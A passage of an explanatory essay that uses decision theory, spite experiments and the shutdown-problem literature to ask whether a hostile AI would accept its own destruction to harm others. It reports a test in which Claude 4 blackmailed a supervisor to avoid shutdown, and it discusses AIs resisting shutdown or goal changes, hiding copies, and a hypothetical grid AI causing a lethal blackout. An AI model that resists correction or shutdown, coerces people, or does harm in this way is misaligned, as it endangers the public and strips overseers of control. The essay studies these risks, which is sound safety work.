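# Would a hostile AI accept its own destruction in order to harm others? Spite, retaliation and self-preservation in game theory

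## What the question asks

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Most of it concerns agents that want something for themselves, such as money, territory or offspring, but some agents would give up part of what they have to leave someone else worse off. The question here is whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system with harmful goals would accept its own destruction to achieve them. Economists, biologists and philosophers developed most of the relevant ideas before such systems existed, while studying soldiers, stinging insects and nuclear powers.

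Suppose a company has put an AI system in charge of balancing a country's power grid. The system has picked up a goal that its operators neither intended nor noticed. It finds a way to black out the whole country for weeks, which would kill many people. If it strikes, the operators will know within minutes what happened and delete every copy of the system. If it holds back, nobody will suspect anything, and it will go on running the grid for years, with whatever opportunities those years bring. A final strike is an act like this blackout, which does great harm and destroys the agent that carries it out.

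To predict whether the system would strike, we need to know what it wants and what it expects from the years ahead. Decision theory and game theory provide terms for describing both.

### Preferences, payoffs and games

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants through its preferences, which are comparisons between options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), preferring tea to coffee means judging tea more desirable or choice-worthy. If an agent can compare any two options in a finite set, and its preferences never run in a circle, then each option can be given a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for the options the agent likes better. An agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that returned it to its original option, and so lose money. Utility summarises preferences and does not measure happiness, so giving a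 machine a utility function implies nothing about whether it feels anything.

When outcomes are uncertain, a choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on how they rank. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer her a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between the other two cities, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she likes both options equally. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability: 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The utilities chosen for Amsterdam and Cardiff are arbitrary, as long as Cardiff's is higher. Setting them at 1 and 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and represent the same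 preferences.

The same procedure works for the grid system. Suppose it ranks a successful final strike above survival, and survival above a failed strike that still leads to its deletion. It would then be indifferent between striking and holding back at some probability of success, and that probability measures how much it values survival.

The procedure cannot compare how good or bad outcomes are for different agents. Two travellers may rank the cities identically and accept the same lotteries, even if the cities range from torment to bliss for one and from bad to slightly less bad for the other. This is a problem for any account of spite (roughly, valuing another's loss for its own sake), because a spiteful agent trades its own losses against someone else's, and the rate of that trade is meaningless unless both losses are measured in a common unit, such as money or offspring.

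Maximising expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's ends, but it is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four difficulties: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Infinite value is the main problem here because it can make weighing harm against survival pointless. An agent that placed infinite value on its own future, and only finite value on everything else, would forgo any amount of harm to others for the slightest increase in its chance of survival.

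So far the grid system has been choosing alone, but its operators also make choices and try to anticipate what it will do, which makes the situation a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example that to kick a rock down a hill you need to know its weight and the slope, but to kick a person down the hill you also need to guess how they will respond. The agents in a game are its players. A strategy is a player's full plan for responding to anything the others might do, and a payoff is the utility that an outcome has for one player. Payoffs need not be selfish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes feeling guilty as well as winning money among the consequences of a game, and the analysis uses only how each player evaluates them. A player can therefore have a high payoff simply because somebody else suffered, and the same mathematics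 applies.

Game theorists look for equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Even so, every player may be worse off than in another possible outcome. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police offer two prisoners separate deals. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 3. If both confess, each gets 2. If only one confesses, the confessor gets 4 and the silent partner gets 0. Confessing gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both confess and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by staying silent.

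When players move in turn, each can reason backwards from the end. The grid system predicts that the operators would want to delete it after a blackout, so it treats choosing to strike as also choosing deletion.

The blackout happens tonight, whereas the benefits of holding back arrive over years, so the comparison also depends on how much the system cares about later payoffs. Economists discount a later payoff by multiplying it by a fixed factor for every year of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff of 100 counts as 90 if it comes next year and 81 if it comes the year after. People certainly behave as if they do something similar. David Hume, in *Of the will and direct passions*, a part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), observed that the same good stirs a violent passion when it is near and only a calm one when it is remote. It is an open question whether an AI system would discount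 at anything like a human rate, or at all. However patient the system is, a 10% yearly risk that the operators will replace it anyway reduces the value of later payoffs in much the same way.

### Rational does not mean reasonable

Decision theorists call an agent rational if it effectively pursues whatever it wants. In this sense, a machine that destroyed itself to black out a country could be rational, though in everyday speech we would call it insane. *Instrumental Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his intention fits his desires and beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether he *ought* to press it. Those who ground reasons for action in the agent's desires have to say yes, while those who ground them in what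 is independently valuable can say no. This dispute is about how to judge him, and we don't need to settle it to predict what he will do or to stop him.

Hume thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it rested on a belief in something that does not exist, or led the agent to choose means that will not achieve the end. It is not contrary to reason, he wrote, "for me to chuse my total ruin" to spare a stranger the least uneasiness, nor to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. By this standard, the grid system makes a mistake if it strikes in the belief that the power will be off for weeks and the engineers restore it in an hour. If the power does stay off for weeks, and the system valued a long blackout more than its own future, it has made no mistake. The wish to hurt others without profit was already familiar in people in 1739, when Hume wrote that an injury could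 make him want another person's harm "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage to myself".

Many game theorists follow the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined utility as whatever an agent's choices consistently tend to bring about. By that definition, a bee, a firm, a country or an AI system can have a utility function, and saying so implies nothing about its inner life. The description may still fit an AI system badly. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, a speculative preprint about AI systems that put no value on their own continuation, concedes that language models trained on human feedback contain no explicit utility function. Saying that such a model "wants" something means that its choices lean in one direction steadily enough to be worth predicting. If they do not, game theory is of no use in analyzing the model.

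### Harm as side effect, as means and as aim

The story left the grid system's hidden goal blank, and the goal could be hostile in quite different ways.

Perhaps the system diverts the country's electricity to complete an enormous calculation. The blackout is then a side effect. If the system had a spare power station, it would use that instead and hurt no one.

Harm can also be a means to something else. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test of Claude 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The experimenters gave the model invented emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It was offering to withhold the harm in exchange for a concession. An agent that wanted to humiliate the supervisor as an end in itself would have had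 no reason to make that offer, except perhaps to win the concession and expose him anyway.

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if harm is its aim, meaning that at least under some conditions it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. They describe how training might produce such an agent. If developers run many systems against each other and keep only the top scorer, dragging down a rival helps as much as doing well, and a system could come to value its rivals' losses for their own sake. If that system were put in charge of a power grid, it might regard a blackout as an achievement. This is a conjecture about training, not a report of an existing system.

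These agents can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Macé and colleagues note that an agent may punish because punishment deters future offences or because it values the offender's suffering. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as punishment deters. The behaviour differs when the harm has no other use, which is often the case with a final strike. If the strike leads to the attacker's deletion, the calculating system can't finish its calculation and the blackmailer loses the existence it was trying to protect, but the spiteful system still gets something it wanted.

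### What counts as destruction

The destruction of a software agent could mean several things, unlike a soldier's death, which is a single event. The agent might mind one kind of destruction and not another.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves. The weights are stored in a file, from which a company can run thousands of copies of the model at once, so ending one running copy destroys little. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems until a message warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. That script could end a session, but the weights stayed on the developers' servers. A system that cares about what its copies accomplish collectively could treat the loss of one copy as minor, while a system whose goals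 refer only to its current run could treat the same loss as total.

Deleting every working copy and the stored weights destroys the system in the full sense, because it permanently ends the system's ability to act. The grid operators attempt this after the blackout, but they succeed only if they find every copy. If the system has hidden one on a rented server abroad, it has not been destroyed, even if the operators believe it has.

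The operators might also leave the system running and change its goals. When Soares and colleagues set out the shutdown problem in 2015, they asked for agents that would tolerate attempts to "alter or turn them off". *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* considers an AI system that pursues one goal until somebody presses a button and a different goal afterwards. Before the press, the system can foresee that its future self will stop working for its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the press even though nothing gets deleted. Mao lists staying in existence and keeping one's goals intact as separate things that a capable system would tend to protect. An agent that cares only about results might rate retraining as worse than deletion, since the retrained system may work against what it was trying to achieve, while an agent that simply wants to go on existing might accept retraining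 without resisting.

### What a threat of shutdown can do

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, armies that shoot deserters do so to make running away at least as bad for a soldier as staying to fight. Thomas Hobbes argues for government in the same way, saying that people keep their promises when the punishment for breaking them is worse than keeping them. The grid operators' readiness to delete a system that attacks is the same kind of threat, and it can restrain only an agent that would lose something by being deleted.

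Many agents would lose something by being destroyed, usually because almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that still exists. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell's line on this, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Survival here is a means to other goals, but the paper describes one way it could become an end in itself, when a system learns to value the steps towards a goal as if they were the goal. In the paper's example, the human wants the system to shut down, but the system collects reward for each step towards shutting down, so it stays on indefinitely to collect more.

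Mao proposes to remove this attachment by building systems that value their own operation only as far as it serves their goal. They would no longer value survival as an end, but this change alone would not stop them from valuing it as a means. Mao accepts that such a system may keep itself running when it correctly judges that its goal requires it. A threat of deletion would therefore still have some influence on the system while it had work left to do.

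At the far end, *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes, as a safety measure, a system whose final goal is to be shut down. Threatening to delete such a system would be offering it a reward. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that covers both ends of this range. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences, an agent that prefers what it expects if it stays on will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers what it expects after shutdown will try to press the button itself. Thorstad, who sets out the proof's assumptions, cautions against assuming that most agents prefer to stay on. An agent may have many goals, and survival may serve one of them without serving the whole set, so its preference depends on what the goals are and how much each one weighs.

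A wrong guess about whether the system values its future would have serious consequences for the operators. If it does, the certainty of deletion may be enough to prevent the blackout. If it does not, deletion is no deterrent, and the operators can protect themselves only by making the blackout impossible to carry out.

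## Spite and what an agent will pay for it

The threat of deletion can deter the grid system only if the system would lose more from being deleted than it would gain from the blackout. If the system wants the harm for its own sake, we need to measure how much it values that harm, which economists do with a single number.

### The spite weight

Suppose one agent gets a payoff of x and somebody else gets y. If the agent is selfish, its utility is simply x. If it is spiteful, its utility is

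x − s × y

where s is the spite weight, the number of units of its own payoff that it would give up to take one unit from the other. Now let the agent pay a cost c to inflict a harm h. Its utility becomes (x − c) − s(y − h), which is a change of sh − c, so it pays if and only if sh is greater than c. With s = 0.5, it would give up $1 to destroy any amount over $2.

An agent with s = 0 is selfish, and one with a negative s is altruistic, since it would give up some of its own payoff to raise the other's. As s grows without bound, the agent approaches a malicious player, who cares only about lowering others' payoffs and would accept any loss to do it. Both payoffs have to be in the same unit, since counting the victim's losses in cents and the agent's in dollars would divide s by a hundred.

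The losses of different victims add up, so a small weight on each can justify a large sacrifice. Suppose 50 million people would each lose one unit in the blackout, and the grid system values its whole future at a million units. The system would strike with any s above 0.02. Yet with s just above 0.02, it would not give up $1 to make a single stranger lose $40, so in small dealings it would look almost entirely selfish.

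### Motives that resemble spite

People and animals harm each other for many reasons, most of which are not spite. An agent with s = 0.5 that can anonymously pay $1 to destroy $3 of another person's money will do so, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1. It will pay whoever the other person is and whatever they have done. Agents with other motives would refuse in at least some circumstances, which distinguishes them from the spiteful agent.

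A selfish agent always refuses to pay a dollar for the destruction, because it gets nothing in return. If the destruction were free, a selfish agent would have no preference, so only a costly choice reliably distinguishes it from a spiteful one.

Envy is a dislike of having less than others, and inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes in either direction. Suppose an agent has $10, another person has $5, and the agent can pay $1 to reduce the other person's money by $3. An envious agent would refuse because it already has more, and an inequity-averse agent would refuse because paying would widen the gap from $5 to $7.

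If the other person had $50 instead, paying would leave the agent with $9 and the other with $47. An envious agent might think the narrower gap was worth a dollar, but an agent that cares only about ranking first would refuse, since it would still be second. An agent that wants the largest possible margin over a rival, rather than just first place, has utility x − y, which is spite with a weight of exactly 1.

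Sadism is a desire for others to suffer. Suppose the $3 belongs to a woman who buried it for a stranger to find one day, and who will die without learning that it has gone. A spiteful agent has a reason to pay to destroy it, because that defeats her wishes, but a sadist doesn't, because nobody suffers. Someone can also suffer while getting what she wants, as a marathon runner does. A sadist would enjoy watching her pain, while a spiteful agent would rather stop her from finishing.

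Vengefulness is spite directed only at those seen as having done wrong, so a vengeful agent will pay to destroy the other person's money if that person has cheated it, but not if they are innocent. An agent that punishes for later gain might also pay after being cheated, hoping for better treatment next time, but it will refuse if the two will never meet again and nobody will find out who destroyed the money.

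Observers seldom get such clean comparisons. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, contrast two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's access to food after a theft, while capuchin monkeys did so when the partner had more, however it had got the food. Watson and colleagues class the chimpanzees' behaviour as punishment and the capuchins' as spite. But a vengeful chimpanzee would act the same way as one that was teaching a lesson, and the capuchins may have been envious. (Biologists also use "spite" for acts that reduce the reproduction of both parties, whatever the motive.)

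Macé and colleagues distinguish three forms of spite by their targets. In generalized spite, the weight s is positive towards other agents in general. In a vengeful agent, it is positive only towards those the agent believes have wronged it or broken some norm, and in group-specific spite, only towards members of a particular group. Macé and colleagues think that a general, unconditional wish to do others serious harm is rare in humans, but that a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. They also think that hostility to outsiders is more widespread than general malice and played a large part in genocides and war crimes.

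The conditional forms are harder to detect. If the grid system were vengeful, its operators might see no sign of spite for years, until it concluded that they had wronged it. If its spite covered only one group, tests involving anyone else would measure that spite's weight as zero.

### Leaving both sides with nothing

The ultimatum game, which economists have studied since the early 1980s, is a simple model of accepting mutual loss. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept or reject it, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount.

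For a spiteful responder, call the whole sum 1 and the share on offer q. Accepting is worth q − s(1 − q), and rejecting is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects when q is less than s(1 − q), which rearranges to

q < s/(1 + s)

With s = 0.25, the responder rejects any offer under 20% of the money. With s = 1, it rejects anything under half, and with s = 4, anything under 80%. A responder with s = 4 would therefore reject $7.90 out of $10 to stop the proposer from keeping $2.10. A malicious player would reject every offer short of the whole sum. Like an agent considering a final strike, the responder can hurt the other side only by giving up what it would otherwise have had.

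Real responders often reject low offers. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) analysed ultimatum games that Roth and colleagues ran in four countries with $10 at stake. In the last of ten rounds, responders accepted every demand of about $5, 82% of demands of about $6 and 65% of higher ones.

Levine found that a fixed spite weight couldn't explain these numbers. He divided the players into spiteful, normal and altruistic groups. To match the acceptance rates, the normal players had to be indifferent between accepting and rejecting when a proposer demanded $7 and left them $3. If s is their spite weight, then 3 − 7s = 0, or s = 3/7. Allowing for the chance of rejection, a proposer with that weight expects a utility of $3.71 from demanding $7 and $3.43 from demanding $6, so it should demand $7. But the normal players demanded $6. People were harsher when responding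 than when proposing, even though both roles drew on the same population.

His solution was to let the weight depend on what the other player is like. Each player has a coefficient a between −1 and 1, negative for spiteful people and positive for altruists. The weight that player i puts on player j's payoff is

(a_i + λa_j)/(1 + λ)

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly players respond to each other's character. The spite weight s is this number with its sign reversed. A greedy demand now has a second effect, because it marks the proposer as spiteful and so makes the responder more willing to hurt him.

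Levine settled on values of −0.9 for 20% of people, −0.22 for 52% and 0.29 for 28%, with λ at 0.45. A normal player, at −0.22, has a spite weight of about 0.06 towards a known altruist and 0.43 towards a known spiteful player. By the s/(1 + s) rule, she would reject offers below 6% of the money from the altruist and below 30% from the spiteful player. This resembles vengefulness, but she is reacting to what the other person is like, and the offer matters to her only as evidence of that.

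Levine admits that he chose these values somewhat arbitrarily from the range that fitted, but he tested them on a different game, in which two players take turns either to grab the larger part of a growing pot or to pass. Under the preferences his model gave them, the players' suboptimal choices cost them about 1.5 cents per game, compared with about 14.5 cents if they had been selfish. Rotemberg, in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, still finds the parameters that Levine's model needs implausible. He attributes the rejections to anger at people who reveal that they lack a minimal level of altruism.

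Another of Levine's cases shows how spite can stay hidden. Nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them, and the price climbs to $9.95 or $10. A buyer can't stop the sale by bidding low, so he has no way to hurt anyone, and spiteful buyers can bid exactly as selfish ones do. Similarly, the grid system's operators couldn't learn anything about its spite weight by watching it in a setting where it can't affect anyone else's payoff.

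People can also reject offers out of a sense of fairness. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, separated the two motives by having the same people also play a dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. Someone who rejects unequal offers out of fairness should give half as a dictator, while someone who rejects them out of spite should give nothing. A selfish person should also give nothing, but should never reject a positive offer.

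The experiments involved 754 adults from one city and 623 students, with €20 to divide in each game. As responders, about 45% of the adults and 19% of the students insisted on an equal split. Of these, 70% of the adults and 72% of the students gave half as dictators, while 17% of the adults and 15% of the students gave nothing. People who insisted on an equal split but gave nothing therefore made up about 8% of the city sample and 3% of the students. In the linear formula, their spite weight must be above 2/3, because they would turn down €8 to stop the proposer from getting €12.

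Some people keep everything as a dictator and reject unequal offers as a responder. Brañas-Garza and colleagues call this pattern an unequivocal symptom of competitive spite. That seems too strong. The two choices together rule out fairness and selfishness as motives, but they are also consistent with envy, since a person who minds being behind and doesn't mind being ahead would make the same choices.

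Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2015), in *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining*, found that impatient people tended to bargain more spitefully. Their 713 participants chose between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later, and played both roles in the ultimatum game. Compared with the most patient participants, the most impatient offered about 4% less of the money and demanded about 6% more. If impatient people had been defending fairness, they should have made higher offers. Their behaviour reduced their partners' expected earnings and had no clear effect on their own earnings.

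These differences are small, and they are correlations in one city. An agent that heavily discounts the future loses less by being destroyed, because it cares less about the years it would miss. If heavy discounting also went with spite in AI systems, which nobody has shown, the systems that would lose least from their own destruction would also tend to be more spiteful.

### Paying to destroy a stranger's money

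Responders in the ultimatum game are reacting to an offer. Other experiments let people destroy money without any provocation.

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into anonymous groups of four. Everyone won or lost money in ten rounds of random bets. Two people in each group, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, got more to bet with and a large gift after the last round. This left the favoured pair with about £11 each on average, and the others with about £6. Each participant could then pay to destroy the others' winnings, at a price that varied by session from 2p to 25p per pound destroyed.

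In the main sessions, 62.5% of participants destroyed something, and the average participant lost almost half of their earnings. The price had no detectable effect on how many people destroyed something, but it did seem to affect how much they destroyed, which fell from an average of about £5.60 at the three lower prices to about £3.15 at the highest.

The linear formula can explain why the number of burners stayed steady if nearly all of them had a weight above 0.25. But under that formula, someone with such a weight would keep burning until there was no money left to spend or to destroy. At the highest price, participants spent only about 15% of their earnings on average, so they seem to have wanted a limited amount of destruction.

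Much of this burning was probably not generalized spite. The less favoured participants burned more of other players' undeserved gifts than of their bet winnings. The favoured participants expected others to burn their money and often retaliated in advance. One of them wrote "So I fried them first" about the other players, after receiving a gift and also winning the most.

In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed the reason for pre-emptive retaliation by carrying out only one randomly chosen player's decisions, so if a participant's choices counted, nobody else's did. Almost half the participants still burned money, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings. But three in four behaved as if they wanted to level the group's incomes, so envy or a dislike of inequality may explain much of the remaining destruction.

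Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to rule out that explanation too in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*. Forty students at Tilburg University worked in fixed, anonymous pairs, and each earned money by filling in questionnaires about magazine advertisements. The number of questionnaires varied at random, so partners could expect equal earnings. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's money, without paying or gaining anything. In one version, victims could see exactly what their partners had done. In the other, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so a victim usually couldn't tell how much of the loss was deliberate.

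Students destroyed their partner's money in 8.5% of decisions when the partner could see it, and in 39.4% when they could hide it. Those who expected to be poorer than their partners were no more destructive than the rest, which is evidence against envy as the motive. Destruction jumped in the final round of both versions. In the open version, this was probably because the victim could no longer retaliate.

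Because the destruction was free, the result shows at most that many students had a spite weight above zero. It doesn't show how large the weight was, since any positive s is enough when c is 0. A few of the destructive choices could have come from students who didn't care either way.

Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, charged people to destroy another person's money and let them decide only once. More people destroyed money when chance might have destroyed it anyway. One way to fit this into the formula is to count guilt as part of c, so that c is lower for the same harm when a person has an excuse.

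The experiment by Watson and colleagues produced far less spite. They recruited 346 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. After earning points in a short game, each participant could spend up to 10 points to raise or lower a partner's score by three points for every point spent. The earlier experiments did not let participants raise a partner's score. The partner was a computer program, but participants thought it was a person. Only 8.4% lowered the score, while 66.5% raised it and the rest left it alone. Lowering it required a spite weight above 1/3.

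Some participants first read an invented report of what earlier players had done. Those who read about spiteful players were less generous than those who read about altruistic ones, but most still chose to help.

The gap between 62.5% and 8.4% has several possible causes. Watson and colleagues charged a higher price than Zizzo and Oswald, offered a way to help, and gave nobody a conspicuous and undeserved advantage. Each of these should reduce destruction, but because the experiments differed in all three, we can't say how much each contributed.

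*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combines 95 studies with a total of 24,086 participants. On average, participants destroyed other people's income in about 30% of cases, with no prospect of financial gain. The rate ranged from 14% in some games with rounds of punishment and counter-punishment to 60% in games designed to produce feuds. In the money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, people destroyed less often when it cost them something and more often when the victim was an outsider. These figures include destruction motivated by envy, retaliation and dislike of unfairness as well as spite, so they are not estimates of how many people are spiteful.

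### Confusion and the wish to please the experimenter

A sceptic could say that most of these people weren't spiteful. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and others may have thought that the experimenters wanted them to destroy money, since giving people a button for it seems to invite them to press it.

Zizzo and Oswald tried to prevent confusion. Participants practised beforehand, and in about half of the 1998 sessions the experimenters also told them aloud that they could not gain money by eliminating other people's winnings. Among those who seemed to understand the experiment, 58% burned other people's money in sessions with the spoken warning, compared with 67% in sessions without it, but the average loss was higher with the warning, at 58% of earnings rather than 46%. Some people probably burned by mistake, but if mistakes explained most of the burning, the warning should have reduced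 it much more.

Confusion is a bigger problem for Watson and colleagues, because they found only 29 spiteful people. Only 16 of them answered a later question about what they had done, and nine correctly said that they had lowered their partner's score. If only those nine meant to do it, the rate of deliberate spite falls to 2.6%. The others may have misunderstood or been ashamed to admit it, and we can't tell which from the data.

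The possibility that people were trying to please the experimenter is harder to rule out. Abbink and Sadrieh addressed it by placing the choice within a long, tedious marketing task. Their comparison between open and hidden destruction is stronger evidence against it. Students had the same opportunity to destroy money in both versions, so a simple wish to please the experimenter should have produced similar rates. Instead, destruction was more than four times as common when the victim couldn't identify it. Still, there were only 40 students, and some of them might have inferred from the random destruction that destroying money was the point of the exercise.

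Watson and colleagues argue that earlier experiments exaggerated spite by offering people a choice between destroying money and doing nothing. They also suspect that researchers published the experiments that found spite and not the others. Karakostas and colleagues looked for that bias and found no sign of it; if anything, the bias ran the other way. They also found more destruction in field experiments than in laboratory ones, which counts against the view that spite is a product of the laboratory.

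Some people seem to pay to hurt strangers who have done nothing to them. When destruction has a real price and helping is also an option, probably fewer than a tenth of people choose harm. The much higher rates come from experiments that made harm cheap or gave participants a grievance.

### From small change to survival

None of these participants risked anything like their own destruction. Those in the online game earned 65 cents on average. Zizzo and Oswald guaranteed everyone £3 and raised any negative final balance to zero, so burning cost nothing for anyone who expected to lose everything anyway. But people who ended up with a negative balance were about as common among the burners as among everyone else, so this incentive doesn't seem to explain the result.

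A responder who rejects an offer in the ultimatum game gives up a windfall but keeps everything she had before the game. Zizzo and Oswald note that people bargain in much the same way over large sums as over small ones, which is some evidence that responders will give up more than a trivial amount to reject an offer. But a larger sum in these games is still a windfall, whereas a destroyed agent loses what it already had, along with every later chance to act.

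Levine warns that his linear formula would be unsuitable where the stakes are large. Someone who pays 25p to destroy a stranger's pound has a spite weight of at least 0.25. According to the formula, that person would also give up £100,000 in savings to destroy a little over £400,000 of the stranger's. Hardly anyone would do this, because people value their last pounds more than their spare ones and their desire to do harm seems to run out.

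An AI system may or may not value every victim's loss equally. The earlier calculation assumed that the grid system would value the fifty-millionth victim's loss as much as the first, so a weight of 0.02 was enough for it to strike. If it instead valued harm at the square root of the total, the 50 million units would count as about 7,071, and it would need a weight above 141 to give up a future worth a million. We can't learn from experiments on people which kind of system the operators have.

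## What an agent loses when it is destroyed

We assumed that the grid system's future was worth a million units to it. To estimate this survival value, we need to work out everything the system expects to gain, by its own goals, from continuing to exist. A system with years of unfinished work loses a great deal when its operators delete it, while one that has finished its work, or expects to be deleted next week anyway, loses very little.

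### Why most goals give a reason to survive

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell's argument that the task of fetching coffee gives a sufficiently intelligent machine a reason to disable its off-switch. Curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi would do the same, according to Russell.

In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) traces this reasoning to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. Omohundro argued from microeconomics that an efficient goal-directed system would try to improve its own efficiency, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its main goal was. Nick Bostrom later restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same few intermediate ones. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence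 and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could have a trivial goal or a terrible one.

Written out, the argument for self-preservation has four premises:

- The agent has a goal that it has not yet achieved.
- The goal will go better if the agent keeps operating than if it stops and others carry on without it.
- The agent understands this and acts on it.
- Staying in operation costs less, measured by the same goal, than the agent's further work is worth.

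If all four are true, the agent has a reason to avoid destruction, even without fear or a love of existence. Conitzer cites an experiment with game-playing programs driven only by curiosity. Death only sent them back to the start of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the start had become too familiar.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied how many goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. They used Markov decision processes, which model an agent moving between states, where the next state depends only on the current one and the agent's action. A reward function assigns each state a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much as possible. According to Saklakov's summary in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), in a broad class of these models, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid states that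 cut off the agent's later options, including shutdown.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it choose among three other final states. If we give all four states random rewards from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of the possible reward functions. With 99 other final states, staying on would be optimal for 99% of reward functions, because shutdown would be only one of 100 possible outcomes.

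Saklakov sometimes restates "most" as "almost all", a stronger claim that would be false in the four-state example. A more serious limitation is that developers don't draw goals at random. The theorem is a reasonable guide if we know nothing about what an agent wants, but once we know something about its goal, we can check the four premises directly.

### Goals that give little reason to survive

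An agent may lose little by being destroyed if it can finish its goal first. Suppose the grid system has the goal of completing one enormous calculation and needs only the electricity it can divert in a few minutes. If it can finish and store the answer before the operators delete it, it loses almost nothing by being deleted. It would therefore accept its own destruction to complete the calculation, causing a blackout as a side effect.

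Goldstein and Robinson explain why an agent may still have some reason to survive after achieving its goal. They imagine a system that wants to have made at least a thousand paperclips, maximises expected utility and never becomes completely certain of anything. After making a million paperclips, it might be 99.999% confident of success, but it can still reduce the remaining doubt by recounting them or making more. It therefore always has a reason to continue, which they call entrenchment. They worry that the system will keep using resources until it competes with humanity. But if success is worth 1 to the system, removing that doubt is worth at most 0.00001, so it would give up its existence for any larger gain. They think a goal with a deadline is less prone to entrenchment, although a system unsure of the date might keep working after the deadline.

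An agent with a short time horizon also loses less when it is destroyed. Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control whether somebody presses its shutdown button. Developers who want a system to tolerate shutdown therefore have a reason to make it impatient. But if the system turns out to be hostile, its impatience will also make the threat of deletion less effective.

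An agent may also have a good substitute. Mao imagines a system whose goal is to preserve and expand human knowledge. After five years of work, it learns that a more capable successor is available. If it cares only about the goal, it will support the replacement and tell its operators where its own abilities fall short. A copy with the same goal can be a substitute too.

Mao uses a formula to define a system that cares about its existence only for the sake of its goal. Take two states of the world, s and s′ (here s is a state, not the spite weight), which are identical except that the system is running in one and not in the other. The system is existentially indifferent if

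U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

where U is the system's utility and G measures how far it has achieved its goal. Being switched on adds nothing to its utility beyond what it adds to the goal.

A system that fits this definition still has instrumental reasons to survive, so Mao proposes a further constraint that would stop it from treating its own existence as something it can plan to secure. Mao admits that a capable system might get around the constraint by planning for "task continuity" instead, and nobody has shown how to prevent that.

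Some goals make destruction attractive to an agent. Goldstein and Robinson propose a system whose only final goal is to be shut down. Conitzer would make shutdown a system's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The system would run in a fairly weak sandbox (a restricted computing environment), with a shutdown button just outside and a much stronger sandbox around both. It would do its work unless it could break out of the weak sandbox, in which case it would press the button before using its abilities for anything else.

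A system whose goal is to be shut down might harm people to achieve it. Conitzer warns that it might shut itself down "by blowing up the world". Goldstein and Robinson mention a system that uses a bomb to destroy itself along with a large part of the population, and one that regards every copy as part of itself and tries to destroy the whole world so that none survives. Such a system might also behave as badly as it can until its operators switch it off. To remove that incentive, Goldstein and Robinson suggest first reducing a misbehaving system's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, without completing the shutdown. Doing its assigned work would then be a better way for the system to get itself shut down.

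### Death as a reward of zero

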